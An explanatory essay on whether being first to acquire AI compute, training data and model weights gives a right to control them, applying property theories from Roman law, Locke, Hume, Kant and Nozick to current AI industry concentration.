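# Does acquiring compute, data and model weights first give a right to control them?

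## What does it mean to own compute, data or model weights?

First acquisition means coming to hold a thing before anyone else does, by taking, making or buying it. Philosophers have argued for centuries, mostly about land, over whether and on what conditions this gives the holder a right to keep the thing and decide what happens to it. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because a few companies hold much of what is needed to build the most capable systems. One possible defence of their position is that they took what nobody owned, worked on it, or paid for it before others did.

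The defence has to cover three quite different resources. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what a model does. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy.

The number of companies this concerns is small, though it depends a little on how one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counted 95 models for 2025 on a hand-picked list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Industry alone produced 87 of them and universities alone produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Fewer companies make the highest-scoring models. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, relaunched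 its main index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with a top score of 58. Google's best model came next at 50. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the firm ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Two weeks later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record on a different index, again for an Anthropic model. Compute is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

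Philosophers have written a great deal about first acquisition, but very little about how it applies to compute, data or model weights. Furendal (2024) describes his chapter, *Collective ownership of AI*, as the first systematic discussion of that subject. Anyone who asks whether being first justifies control of AI therefore has to take theories developed for things like land and fruit and see how well they apply.

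### What an owner has

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) divides title to a tangible thing, meaning the standing of being its rightful owner, into what are normally four parts. The owner has a liberty to use the thing within the ordinary rules of conduct, so owning a gun does not permit someone to shoot a neighbour. The owner also has a right to exclusive possession, so everyone else has a duty not to take the thing or trespass on it. The other two parts are powers, meaning abilities to change what other people may do. The owner can license someone to do what would otherwise be a trespass, as a host does by inviting a guest to dinner, and can transfer the whole title to someone else.

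A company that owns a warehouse of AI chips may run its own programs on them, keep others out, rent the chips out by the hour, and sell them. Different people can hold these rights. A tenant, for example, may use a flat and keep strangers out of it, but cannot sell it. The law can also limit one of these rights without ending ownership. Some countries let walkers cross private land, and a city may forbid the owner of a historic building to demolish it. For this reason, many theorists describe ownership as a bundle of rights whose contents vary from case to case, though others disagree and treat property as a single relation between a person and a thing.

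Theorists also disagree about which part of the bundle matters most. The usual answer is the right to exclude. Katz and Dagan, two legal theorists whom the entry discusses, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda, meaning to decide what the thing is for. This view seems to fit AI companies rather well. A developer that sells access to its model to anyone who can pay excludes hardly anybody but still decides what the model will and will not do.

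None of this shows that a resource ought to have a private owner. A society can treat it as common property, open to all under rules of fair use, like a public park. It can also treat it as collective property, whose use the community decides, like a military base, or assign it to a particular person or firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the prospect of endless conflict over scarce things, which people sometimes cite to justify private property, only establishes a need for rules of some kind. Similarly, somebody has to decide who runs what on AI chips, but it does not follow that the first buyer should.

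Furendal argues that AI in the broadest sense is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, which are poor candidates even for intellectual property. Nobody owns machine learning, but people can own particular things they build with it, and he thinks GPT-4 is arguably OpenAI's property. Whether a model's weights can be owned depends on what counts as property. If property covers only what a person can physically possess, a company owns the disks that store the weights but not the weights themselves. On a broader concept, which covers any transferable right, weights easily qualify, as do patents and bank balances.

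### Three principles for judging a holding

The first-come defence is a claim about history, so it needs a theory on which history can settle who owns what. The best-known modern one is by the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), whose chapter *Distributive Justice*, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, sets out three principles. Justice in acquisition concerns how a thing that nobody holds may become someone's. Justice in transfer concerns how it may pass from one person to the next, by exchange or gift but not by fraud. Rectification concerns what people owe one another when somebody has broken either of the first two.

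One example can illustrate all three principles. A woman finds a piece of driftwood on a beach that belongs to nobody, takes it home and carves it into a stool. If the first principle allows this, the stool is hers. She sells it to a neighbour, and under the second principle it becomes his. A thief then steals it and sells it to a dealer who doesn't know it was stolen. The dealer paid a fair price, but the thief had no title to pass on, so the neighbour still has a claim to the stool. The third principle covers how to put this right, which might mean that the dealer returns the stool and the thief refunds her money.

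Nozick held that in a wholly just world, people would be entitled to exactly the holdings that they acquired under the first principle or received under the second from someone already entitled to them. Valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion, and in the same way, just transfers after a just first acquisition lead to a just holding. But Nozick noted that although a conclusion is true if someone could have validly derived it from true premises, a holding is not just merely because it could have come about justly. A thief has no right to what he stole, even though his victims could have given it to him.

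Nozick barely specified the principles. He called each a complicated truth and declined to formulate it, apart from a condition, adapted from John Locke, on how a first taker may affect other people. On rectification he mostly asked questions, such as how far back one must go in correcting past injustices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes a well-known objection that arises from this gap. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that accidentally rolls out of one kitchen and downhill into another, where a man innocently takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick would have to say that the pin had changed owners, which is absurd. The entry's answer is that Nozick never claimed that every blameless process creates a title; some do and others don't, and he failed to explain which. That seems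 right, and it means that an AI company can't establish that it is entitled to a resource just by showing that it did nothing wrong in getting it.

Many philosophers reject the theory. Some hold that justice depends on how much each person has now, or on need or merit, regardless of how people acquired their holdings. They can still use Nozick's three headings to sort the questions, because anyone who defends a holding by saying "we were first" has already agreed to be judged on how they acquired it.

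### How a developer comes to have a model

A developer begins by getting chips and power, almost all of which already have owners. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly every leading AI chip. Firms such as Nvidia supply the chips, and cloud companies install them in data centres, where developers often rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to parent companies with very large numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a laboratory may not be able to use many of them, because the parent rents some out or needs them for other work. Nozick's principle of transfer covers all of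 this, though a developer that rents chips gets only a licence to use them, and the cloud company remains the owner.

Next the developer gathers text and images, some of which it takes, some it buys and some it makes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, and puts its training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Anthropic took some of this from the open web, using Common Crawl, a public repository of copied web pages, and its own crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, which collected material from March 2024 to July 2026. It paid rightsholders for commercial licences to other material. It also used private datasets from third parties and "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books. Users supplied more by sending feedback or choosing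 to let the company train on their chats. The rest is synthetic data, which other AI models generated.

The summary gives no proportions for these sources, which is fairly typical. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades them, found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but lacked it. It gave the Claude Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. This is awkward for a historical theory of ownership, because outsiders cannot check whether a developer acquired its material justly if they cannot find out how it was acquired.

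To train the model, engineers then set up a very large network of numbers, and a program works through the data, adjusting the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a text. Further rounds reward the kinds of answer the developer wants. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days. The final numbers are the weights. They did not exist before training, so the developer took them from nobody, and of the three resources they look most like something that somebody made. But the developer made them largely from other people's writing, and often on other people's machines.

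Last, the developer sells access, usually by keeping the weights on servers it controls and letting customers send requests and receive answers through an interface called an API. Stanford HAI found that this was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Customers get a licence with conditions but do not receive the model itself. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its Claude models to develop competing ones, according to a company document quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

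| | Compute | Training data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two parties use it at once? | No: an hour of a chip's full capacity goes to one job or another | Yes: copying a text leaves the original where it was | Yes: any number of copies can run, if each has chips |
| Can the holder keep others out? | Yes, with locks and passwords | Only partly, once the material is on the open web | Yes, while the file stays secret; hardly, after publication |
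| Who made it? | Chip designers, foundries, builders and power companies | Mostly writers, artists, programmers and ordinary users; partly AI models | The developer's staff, using compute and data |
| How does a developer come to hold it? | By buying or, very often, renting | By copying, licensing, buying, collecting from users and generating | By training, or by downloading a published file |

The first row probably matters most. Hume and others thought that property rules make sense only where things are scarce. Chips are scarce in this sense, because if one company reserves them, another goes without. But one party's use of texts or weights does not by itself stop anyone else's, so a right to keep others away from them needs some other reason, such as rewarding those who made them or the danger of letting everybody have them.

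### Holding, owning and deciding for others

Disputes about AI companies often mix up three questions: who holds a resource, who rightly owns it, and who may rightly use it to make decisions for other people. The first is a question of fact. If a hacker copies a company's model weights, both the hacker and the company hold them.

Owning something takes more than possessing it. Hume thought it also takes social convention, so that property consists of goods "whose constant possession is establish'd by the laws of society". Locke thought people could own things before there were any laws. If Locke is right, legal and moral title can differ, and a court's ruling that a developer owns its weights would not settle whether the developer ought to own them. Furendal is careful to say only that OpenAI can license GPT-4 as it sees fit "under the current legal framework".

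Authority is harder to separate from ownership, because owning a thing always involves deciding about it. Nozick described the core of a property right in X as the right to determine what shall be done with X, within the limits set by other people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory. She may close it for her own reasons, even if the closure ruins the town, and if her workers occupy the building she can call the police to remove them at public expense. But she may not order her former workers to move to another city, or fine the shopkeepers who complain. Doing so would require what philosophers call legitimate authority, a right to make decisions that bind other people, and owning a factory does not give her that right.

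With AI, it is harder to separate decisions about one's own property from decisions about what other people can do. OpenAI's products serve around one billion people, according to Epoch AI. When the company changes what its models will refuse to do, it is deciding about its own product and also about what many people can get done. Even the owners may have little part in the decision. Furendal notes that in large companies, managers and executives arguably hold the real control, while the shareholders own the firm. Citizens outside the firm can only react to the managers' decisions or try to limit them through regulation.

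## Why would being first create a right?

The fact that a company was the first to take something nobody owned doesn't by itself show that others must leave it alone. That conclusion needs a further premise about why being first creates a right. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, and they disagree about how much a first taker gets as well as why.

### Taking what nobody owns

The oldest version of this idea is a rule of Roman law. The second-century jurist Gaius wrote in his *Institutes* that things belonging to nobody become the property of the first person to take them. Philosophers call this theory first occupancy. Gaius's examples were wild animals, birds and fish, and he thought a hunter owned an animal only as long as he controlled it. If it gets out of sight or becomes hard to recapture, the next person to catch it owns it. *Justinian's Institutes* (535) kept the rule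 and applied it even on someone else's land. The landowner may forbid the hunter to enter, but the hunter still owns any bird he catches there.

Roman lawyers disagreed about what counts as taking something. In *Digest 41.1.1–5 with the Accursian Gloss*, an extract from Justinian's collection of earlier jurists' writings with medieval notes, Gaius reports that Trebatius thought a hunter owns an animal as soon as he has wounded it badly enough to be able to catch it, provided he keeps chasing it. Most jurists thought he had to catch it first, because many things can prevent the capture.

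Gaius and Justinian both credited the rule to natural reason but didn't give the reasoning. Presumably it is that nobody owns the animal, so the hunter wrongs nobody by taking it, and therefore it is his. The last step doesn't follow. The premises show that the hunter was free to take the animal, but ownership also puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, and the argument doesn't explain why his taking it would create that duty.

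The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that the right comes from an agreement. In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he began from the premise that God gave the earth to everyone in common, so at first each person could take and use what he needed. As people multiplied and wanted better food and houses, sharing everything became inconvenient. But nobody can make a thing his own just by deciding to, since others can't tell what he has decided and may want the same thing. Grotius concluded that people must have agreed to have property, either openly, by dividing things up, or tacitly, by accepting that whatever anyone had occupied was his.

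Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, argued that being first creates a right only because people agreed that it would. He thought that before this agreement, people could lawfully take what someone else had already marked out for himself. He reasoned that people are equals by nature, and that a mere bodily act such as seizing a thing cannot reduce the rights of one's equals unless they consent.

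An agreement would explain the duties well, since people can bind themselves, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Grotius inferred the agreement from how useful it would have been, but people often fail to make useful agreements, and a tacit understanding among ancient herdsmen would not obviously bind anyone born later. He also thought the people who introduced property would have kept an exception for extreme need, so that someone who takes food to stay alive is not a thief. A first taker who relies on this theory therefore gets only the rights the others would have been willing to grant, which may be less than he wants.

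### Mixing labour with things

Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), set out to explain property without any agreement. If people had needed the consent of all mankind before they could eat, he wrote, they would have starved in the midst of plenty. His best-known argument has four steps:

1. Everyone owns their own person, and therefore their own labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes labour with it.
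3. Nobody else has a right to that labour.
4. So nobody else has a right to the thing, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others.

Locke defined labour broadly. It includes picking up acorns and drawing water from a fountain. He also reported, with approval, that people think a hare belongs to whoever is chasing it. Land takes more effort, and a man owns as much as he tills, plants and can use the product of. The owner need not do the work himself, since Locke counted turf cut by a servant as the master's property. This would help a company claim ownership, since other people do nearly all of its work.

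Locke supported the argument with a question about acorns. A man gathers some under an oak, takes them home, boils, eats and digests them. By the end they are surely his, so when did they become his? Locke answered that if the first gathering didn't make them his, nothing later could. *A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* places this among step-by-step arguments like the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, which are known for leading people astray. In this case, eating the acorns plainly could make them his. Once he has eaten them they are part of his body, and nobody may take them out again, whether or not he ever owned them. The eighteenth-century English divine Thomas Rutherforth pointed out that the man might simply have been using his share of a common right to eat. If so, he can eat the acorns without owning them or waiting for mankind's permission, and he won't starve.

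Most critics have objected to the second step. Nozick, although he accepted much of Locke, asked why mixing something one owns with something one doesn't should be a way of gaining the second thing rather than losing the first. If a man pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly through the water, he loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea.

In *Two Worries about Mixing One's Labour* (1983), Jeremy Waldron imagined someone dropping a ham sandwich into an unowned vat of wet cement, which then sets. Even if the sandwich is still his, that is a poor reason to give him the concrete block, since owning the block wouldn't let him eat the sandwich. Waldron also doubted that labour can be mixed with an object at all, because labour is an action, and an action can't be an ingredient in an object the way an egg can be in a cake.

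Hume objected to Locke's argument in 1740, in "Of the rules, which determine property", a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that a worker alters a thing, and joins his labour to it only in a figurative sense. Kant thought that Locke had mistaken a sign of ownership for its cause. In *The Science of Right* (1797), he argued that working a field merely shows other people that someone has taken it, which plenty of other signs can do with less effort. He also argued that changes to the soil can't belong to anyone who doesn't already own the soil.

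A defender can answer that farming isn't much like spilling juice, because the farmer works on purpose and improves the land. That is true, but then his claim rests on the purpose and the improvement rather than on the mixing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats the idea of mixing as rhetoric that strengthens other arguments for property.

Locke also makes the argument from improvement, estimating that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of useful things, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. But the argument seems to justify less than ownership. Suppose a wild field yields one sack of grain a year and a man's work raises this to ten. He has a good case for keeping the nine sacks he added. It is less clear why he should also get the original sack and the field itself, a question Nozick raised about added value. Locke's own example of a loaf raises another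 difficulty, because if labour earns a share of the value, a great many people have earned a share in the loaf. Locke counted the ploughman, reaper, thresher and baker, then those who broke in the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber, before he gave up listing them.

Locke has a stronger argument about the person who wants the field after someone else has cleared it. If equally good land is free next door, this latecomer could do the same work himself. He wants "the benefit of another's Pains", as Locke put it, and has no right to it. This explains quite well why taking the field is wrong, without the obscure idea of mixing labour with land. The argument depends on the free land next door, though, and is much weaker without it.

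### A rule that could have been different

Hume thought that first possession creates a right by convention, and that it is a mistake to look for a natural tie between a person and a thing. On his account, people need to be secure in what they hold, because goods are scarce and easy to carry off. Giving each thing to whoever could use it best would defeat that purpose, since people are partial judges and would quarrel over every case. They therefore need a general rule that ignores merit. They settle on first possession because leaving things ownerless for long invites violence, and the first possessor is the person who most catches their attention.

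On this view a first taker has a real right, but only because people do better with a rule about who owns what than without one. The right implies no special merit on his part. Hume, in *Of the transference of property by consent*, conceded that such rules "depend very much on chance" and often leave people with things that don't suit them. He suspected that the imagination, more than public benefit, had fixed their details. In his example, someone who lands on a small desert island gets all of it, because the mind easily takes it in as one object, but on an island the size of Great Britain he gets only the part he occupies.

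Hume used an old story to show that it can be impossible to say who took possession first. Two Greek colonies heard that a nearby city stood empty, and each sent a messenger to claim it. The messengers raced, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear into the city gate before his rival reached it. Philosophers had long disputed who had won. Hume thought the question had no answer, because neither touching a gate nor hitting it with a spear is really possession of a city, and there is no exact standard in the imagination for deciding which comes closer.

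American judges faced a similar question in *Pierson v. Post* (1805). Post and his hounds were chasing a fox across waste land in New York when Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed the fox and carried it off. The state's supreme court found for Pierson. Justice Tompkins held for the majority that pursuit alone gives no right, and that a hunter must kill, trap or mortally wound the animal. He reasoned that if flushing out or chasing an animal were enough, there would be endless quarrels and lawsuits. Justice Livingston dissented. He wanted to encourage fox hunting because foxes eat poultry, and he thought few people would bother if a stranger could take the prize at the last moment. Locke's rule about the hare would apparently have given the fox to Post.

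Later scholars have built on the majority's preference for a clear rule. Carol Rose, in *Possession as the Origin of Property* (1985), argued that possessing something largely means telling other people that one claims it. The law rewards those who do so clearly and promptly, because this keeps others from wasting effort on the same thing. She also noted that a sign works only for people who can read it. American courts did not recognise Native Americans' uses of land as possession, because settlers looked for things like fences and ploughed fields.

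Richard Epstein, in *Possession as the Root of Title* (1979), admitted that it is hard to show why one person's taking should bind the whole world. But he thought the alternatives were no easier to justify. If everyone jointly owned everything at the start, people would need a collective decision before they could use anything, and somebody would have to explain where the joint ownership came from. He also argued that a vast number of existing titles go back to first possession, and that abandoning the rule would unsettle them all. This last argument should help the owner of an old farm more than the first holder of a new kind of resource, because few titles to the new resource exist yet.

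A clear rule can still be costly, because rewarding whoever comes first gives people a reason to race. The economist Dean Lueck worked out what this can cost in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995). Suppose a mine is worth 100 to whoever holds it, but nobody can use it for another ten years. Claiming it today costs 100. Claiming it in ten years will cost only 30 in today's money, because by then there will be a road. One person acting alone would wait and gain 70. With several equal rivals, each does better by claiming slightly before the others, so the date gets earlier until someone claims the mine today for 100 and the race has used up the entire gain of 70.

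The result changes if the rivals' costs differ. If one of them can claim the mine today for 60 while the rest would still have to pay 100, he can claim it just before they would and keep 40. Lueck argued that the law often limits the waste by settling ownership at a stage when few people are well placed to compete. He also found a different kind of waste where people can own only what they catch and not the whole stock, as with fish in the sea, because each fisherman then has a reason to take too much.

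The economic case for first possession is strong where a resource is easy to take and others can easily see who took it, as with wild berries, but weak where people spend heavily to get it first. Even where the case is strong, an auction or a lottery would also produce one definite owner, and might do so without a race to claim the resource.

### How can one person bind everyone else?

Hume's convention and Grotius's agreement both involve many people. Anyone who defends first acquisition without relying on either has to explain how one person, acting alone, can impose duties on millions who had no say.

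Kant argued that when a person claims an object as his own, he also claims that everyone else now has a duty to keep off it. But people are equally free, and one person's will can't make law for the others, which seems to rule out gaining a right by taking something first. Kant also held that a ban on owning things would be unreasonable because it would put usable objects beyond anyone's rightful use, so ownership must be possible. To reconcile these claims, he concluded that a first taking gives only a provisional right, which becomes conclusive once a common will that includes everyone confirms it through public law.

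A provisional right still lets the holder resist people who interfere with the thing, and even compel them to join him in setting up a legal order that can settle the matter. Kant wrote that even if everyone else in the world told him to get off his land, theirs would be a one-sided will too, with no more authority to bind him than he has to bind them. His advantage is that he took the thing first and is ready to submit his claim to common laws.

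Someone might object that laws also come from particular people. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, treats this as the general form of Kant's problem. People have to make, apply and enforce every law, and their power to do so must be reconciled with the freedom of those it binds. The Kantian answer is that a constitution allows officials to act in everyone's name, while a first taker acts only for himself. How convincing this answer is must depend a good deal on the constitution.

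It is also unclear how far the public may change what the first taker has. Kant wrote that a legal order only secures each person's holdings and doesn't assign them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach of Kant and Rousseau leaves every provisional holding open to review, and to redistribution if serious unfairness appears. Kant also thought that acquisition stays provisional until the original contract extends to the whole human race, which it never has. On this view, an AI developer with a valid title under American law would hold it only provisionally against the rest of the world.

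Allan Gibbard raised a related objection in *Natural Property Rights* (1976) without relying on Kant's theory of the will. Before anyone owns a thing, everyone is free to use it. When one person appropriates it, the others lose that freedom without having agreed to this or done anything wrong. This is particularly awkward for libertarians, who usually insist that nobody may take away another person's rights without consent.

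Bas van der Vossen replies in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* (2015) that a first taker needn't create any new duty. He argues that everyone already has a conditional duty to respect whatever others acquire in the right way, and the taking merely satisfies the condition. For example, a woman who sits down on an empty park bench makes it wrong for anyone else to sit in that spot. People already had a duty not to sit on one another, and she has only changed what that duty requires of them.

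Eric Mack argues similarly in *The Natural Right of Property* (2010) that each person has from the start a right that others not prevent him from making things his own and controlling them afterwards, though not a right to any particular object or to an equal share of the earth. People live by carrying out plans over time with tools and materials, so constantly taking their things would wreck their lives even if their bodies were left alone. Mack allows that this natural right can take the form of a right that others follow the rules of a justifiable property practice, so conventions can settle which acts count as acquiring something.

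These replies seem to answer the complaint that a first taker must be legislating for the rest of the world. But they rely on a duty that existed before the taking, and the grounds for that duty presumably limit how far it reaches. Van der Vossen bases it on people's interests in running their own lives and meeting their needs, including an interest in doing so without asking permission. Those interests are a good reason to let a family keep its house and tools, but a much weaker reason to protect a holding so large that it leaves other people less able to run their own lives.

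Van der Vossen had earlier given first acquisition an even smaller role. He argued that the justification for property comes from a general case for it, and that the acts by which people acquire things only show which things belong to whom. If he is right, someone who says "we were first" has explained why they should own the thing rather than a rival, but still has to explain why anyone should own it at all.

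### Owning a thing or only using it

The woman on the bench has no right to sell her place or leave it to her children, and when she goes home the bench is free again. *The General Rights of Things* takes a similar example from Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre where the seats are common property, but each spectator can call a seat his own while he sits there. Grotius thought people originally held everything this way, and that it was already unjust to push someone out of what he was using, though full property came only later, with agreement. Blackstone, in *Blackstone on Property* (1753), likewise thought that by nature the first person to use a thing gained only "a kind of transient property", which ended when he stopped using it.

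The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four features of such use rights. They cover only what the person is doing with the thing, and they last only while he is doing it. He can't transfer them, and other people may use the same thing as long as they don't interfere with his use. For example, someone may walk through another person's orchard if she doesn't harm the trees.

Several arguments for first acquisition support only a limited or conditional right. Locke's point about starvation shows that people must be free to eat without asking everyone, which requires only a right to use things. The Roman hunter had more than that, since he could sell what he caught, but he lost his title if the animal escaped. For Kant, the first taker owns a thing even when he is away from it, but only provisionally until public law confirms his claim. Mixing one's labour with a thing would, if the argument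 worked, create lasting property, as Locke intended. But he also held that what a person lets spoil belongs to others, and that if crops on enclosed land rot unharvested, anyone else may take the land.

Hume's convention and the economic arguments can support full ownership, with the power to sell and to keep others out indefinitely. Full ownership is far easier to respect than a system of use rights, because a stranger only needs to know what belongs to him and what is open to the public. Under use rights, he would have to find out what the first user was doing with a thing before he could tell whether his own plans would interfere. But full ownership also forbids many harmless uses, such as walking through someone else's orchard. Its simplicity matters a lot for things like shoes, where checking whether someone else is using each pair would be too much trouble. For a few very large and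 valuable holdings, with lawyers and engineers on both sides, finding out who is using what may not be so hard.

Rousseau wanted much tighter limits. In the chapter *Real Property* of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that a first occupant has a right to a piece of land only if nobody already lives there, he takes only what he needs for his subsistence, and he takes possession by working and cultivating the land rather than by an empty ceremony. Work and cultivation, he thought, are the only sign of ownership that others should respect where there is no legal title. His example of an empty ceremony was the Spanish explorer Balboa standing on a beach and claiming the South Seas and all of South America for the crown of Castile. If that were enough, Rousseau remarked, the king could have claimed the whole universe at once from his apartment, except for what other princes already had.

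Scholars disagree about what kind of theory this is. Hasan (2023), in *Property and Possession*, notes that much of *The Social Contract* makes property look like a creation of the social contract, while the remarks on labour and first occupancy sound like Locke. The condition about subsistence would rule out almost any commercial holding, so a modern economy could hardly run on it. But Rousseau was describing what a person may claim before there is any law, and he thought the community could later turn such claims into true property and also limit them. He wrote that however someone had acquired his estate, his right to it was always subordinate to the community's right over everything.

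## How much must a first taker leave for others?

Rousseau would have let a first occupant keep only what he needed to live on. Locke allowed more, but he held that a person who takes something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and must not take more than he can use before it spoils. A proviso is a condition like these, which protects other people when someone acquires an unowned thing. Philosophers who accept first acquisition argue mostly about what the proviso should be, because it largely determines how much a person can gain by being first.

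### Locke's two limits

Locke illustrated the first limit with a river. A man who takes a long drink from it injures nobody, because everyone else still has a whole river to drink from. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, thought the drinker could defend himself much better by pointing out that nobody had lost anything than by citing the labour of dunking his head and opening his mouth.

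It is less clear what "as good" means when land is not like the river. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, took Locke to be giving each person a similar bundle of natural things. Cohen replied with a stricter demand, that a taker must leave others as much as they had before. Mack (2013), in *John Locke on Property*, also rejects the reading on which others must get land as good as the taker's, because then nobody could take the best plot. He thinks they must have as good a portion as they would have had if nobody had taken any land. Locke probably saw no need to choose, since he was describing a world with so much spare land that a taker would satisfy all of these conditions. He was quite strict where land was scarce, holding that nobody could enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent, partly because what remained would not be as good to them as the whole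 had been.

The ban on waste limits rich people very little. Locke saw nothing wrong with swapping plums that would rot in a week for nuts that would last a year, or with swapping the nuts for a piece of metal. Gold doesn't rot, so once people use money, a landowner can sell whatever his family can't eat and keep the proceeds forever. Locke accepted this because he thought a man exceeded his rights by letting things perish uselessly, whatever the size of his holdings.

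Money gives people a reason to enclose far more land, which makes it harder to leave enough for others. Locke answered that people had tacitly agreed to unequal holdings when they agreed to value gold and silver. Mack objects that no such universal agreement took place, and that Locke had set out to explain property without one. He instead defends Locke by interpreting his condition as requiring that each person have at least as much opportunity to make a living by his own efforts as he would have had on open land. A commercial society can meet this condition even after all the land has been taken, because it creates other kinds of work.

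Locke thought commerce made people richer. He wrote that a king in America, with a large and fertile territory, had worse food, lodging and clothes than a day labourer in England. But Mack points out that in a 1697 essay on the poor law, Locke seems to treat some of the English poor as having no opportunity to work. If owners' enclosures had caused this, the poor had a complaint under Locke's own condition, and Mack thinks the right response would have been to offer them work.

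### Does the last taking spoil all the earlier ones?

Locke held that a first taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described an argument that if this condition fails now, nobody ever met it in a way that gave them permanent property. The argument challenges the common view that there was enough land for everyone in Locke's day but no longer is. Suppose a valley has ten plots, and eleven families arrive one after another. The tenth family can't gain permanent property in the last plot, because that would leave none for the eleventh. But then the ninth family can't gain it either, because its taking would leave the tenth with no plot it could permanently own, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier family, back to the first.

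1. The eleventh family finds no free plot. The tenth family left it nothing to take, and so broke Locke's condition.
2. The tenth family therefore had no right to its plot. But this means that the ninth family took the last plot that anyone could rightfully take, and left the tenth with none. So the ninth family broke the condition too.
3. The same reasoning applies to the eighth family, the seventh, and so on back to the first, which took its plot when the other nine were empty.

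Nozick thought this argument was too quick, because it doesn't distinguish losing the chance to own land from losing the use of land. Suppose the eleventh family can still graze animals and gather food on the open hillside around the valley. It can no longer acquire a plot in the valley, but it can live as it did before. If only the loss of use counts, the tenth family did nothing wrong, and the argument fails at its first step.

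Nozick adopted this weaker condition. In his version, taking an unowned thing does not give someone a permanent, inheritable right to it if losing the freedom to use it makes others worse off. Leaving others fewer things to acquire does not break the condition. Neither does taking some clay, making pots from it and winning customers from another potter, because that potter's loss comes from competition rather than from losing free use of the clay. A taker who would otherwise break the condition can meet it by compensating the people who lose.

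Nozick admitted that as open land shrinks, the people who use it may suffer from crowding. Once somebody owns the hillside too, the eleventh family can't use any land freely. Cohen observed that this has already happened to people without property in the kind of capitalist society Nozick wanted to defend. So Nozick has to show that they get enough in return.

Nozick thought that a system of private property generally does compensate latecomers. It puts resources in the hands of people who can use them productively, and lets someone with a new idea try it without persuading a committee. It also gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. If the eleventh family earns more in wages than it could have got by gathering food, it has no complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Nozick as concerned with each person's overall welfare, so that gains of one kind can make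 up for losses of another.

Whether anyone is worse off depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare their present position with. Nozick's baseline is roughly how well they would have lived if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use. He conceded that this needed more detailed study than he could give it. But four pages later he was sure that the baseline was very low compared with what a society with private property produces, and that people would fall below it only in a catastrophe. Cohen noticed the change of tone and wondered whether one of the two remarks was a slip.

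Nozick had reason to be confident that people would be better off under private property than living off open land, since most jobs provide a better living than foraging. But Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall argued in 2017 that the poorest people in modern states live worse than they could expect to in a band of hunter-gatherers. If they are right, existing societies fail even Nozick's undemanding test. Cohen pointed out that the test also makes Nozick's property rights depend on facts about who gains and who loses, although the theory's admirers often thought it avoided such questions.

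### The waterhole and the new drug

The condition has most force when one person controls something that others need to survive. Nozick took an example from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, in which a traveller reaches the only waterhole in a desert a few miles ahead of others and claims all of it. The others would have drunk from it if he had left it alone. His claim makes them worse off, so he can't take the water and then charge whatever he likes.

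Nozick contrasted this with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that are easy to get. She is the only supplier and sells only on her own terms. A patient who can't afford the drug may die, just as a thirsty traveller may. But if she had left the chemicals alone, there would have been no drug, so the patient is no worse off than before. Other people can still get the same chemicals. Nozick compared her to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. The surgeon has to eat to work, but eating food that anyone can get doesn't deprive the patients of anything.

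Nozick's condition therefore limits the owner of the waterhole but not the researcher, although both control something that other people need to stay alive, because it considers only what someone's taking has deprived others of. This is a sensible way to decide who has caused a loss, but one could accept that the researcher took nothing from her patients and still think she has a duty to help them. Cohen remarked that she isn't quite like the man drinking from the river, since her patients would be much better off if she gave them the drug, whereas nobody would have been better off if he had given his water away.

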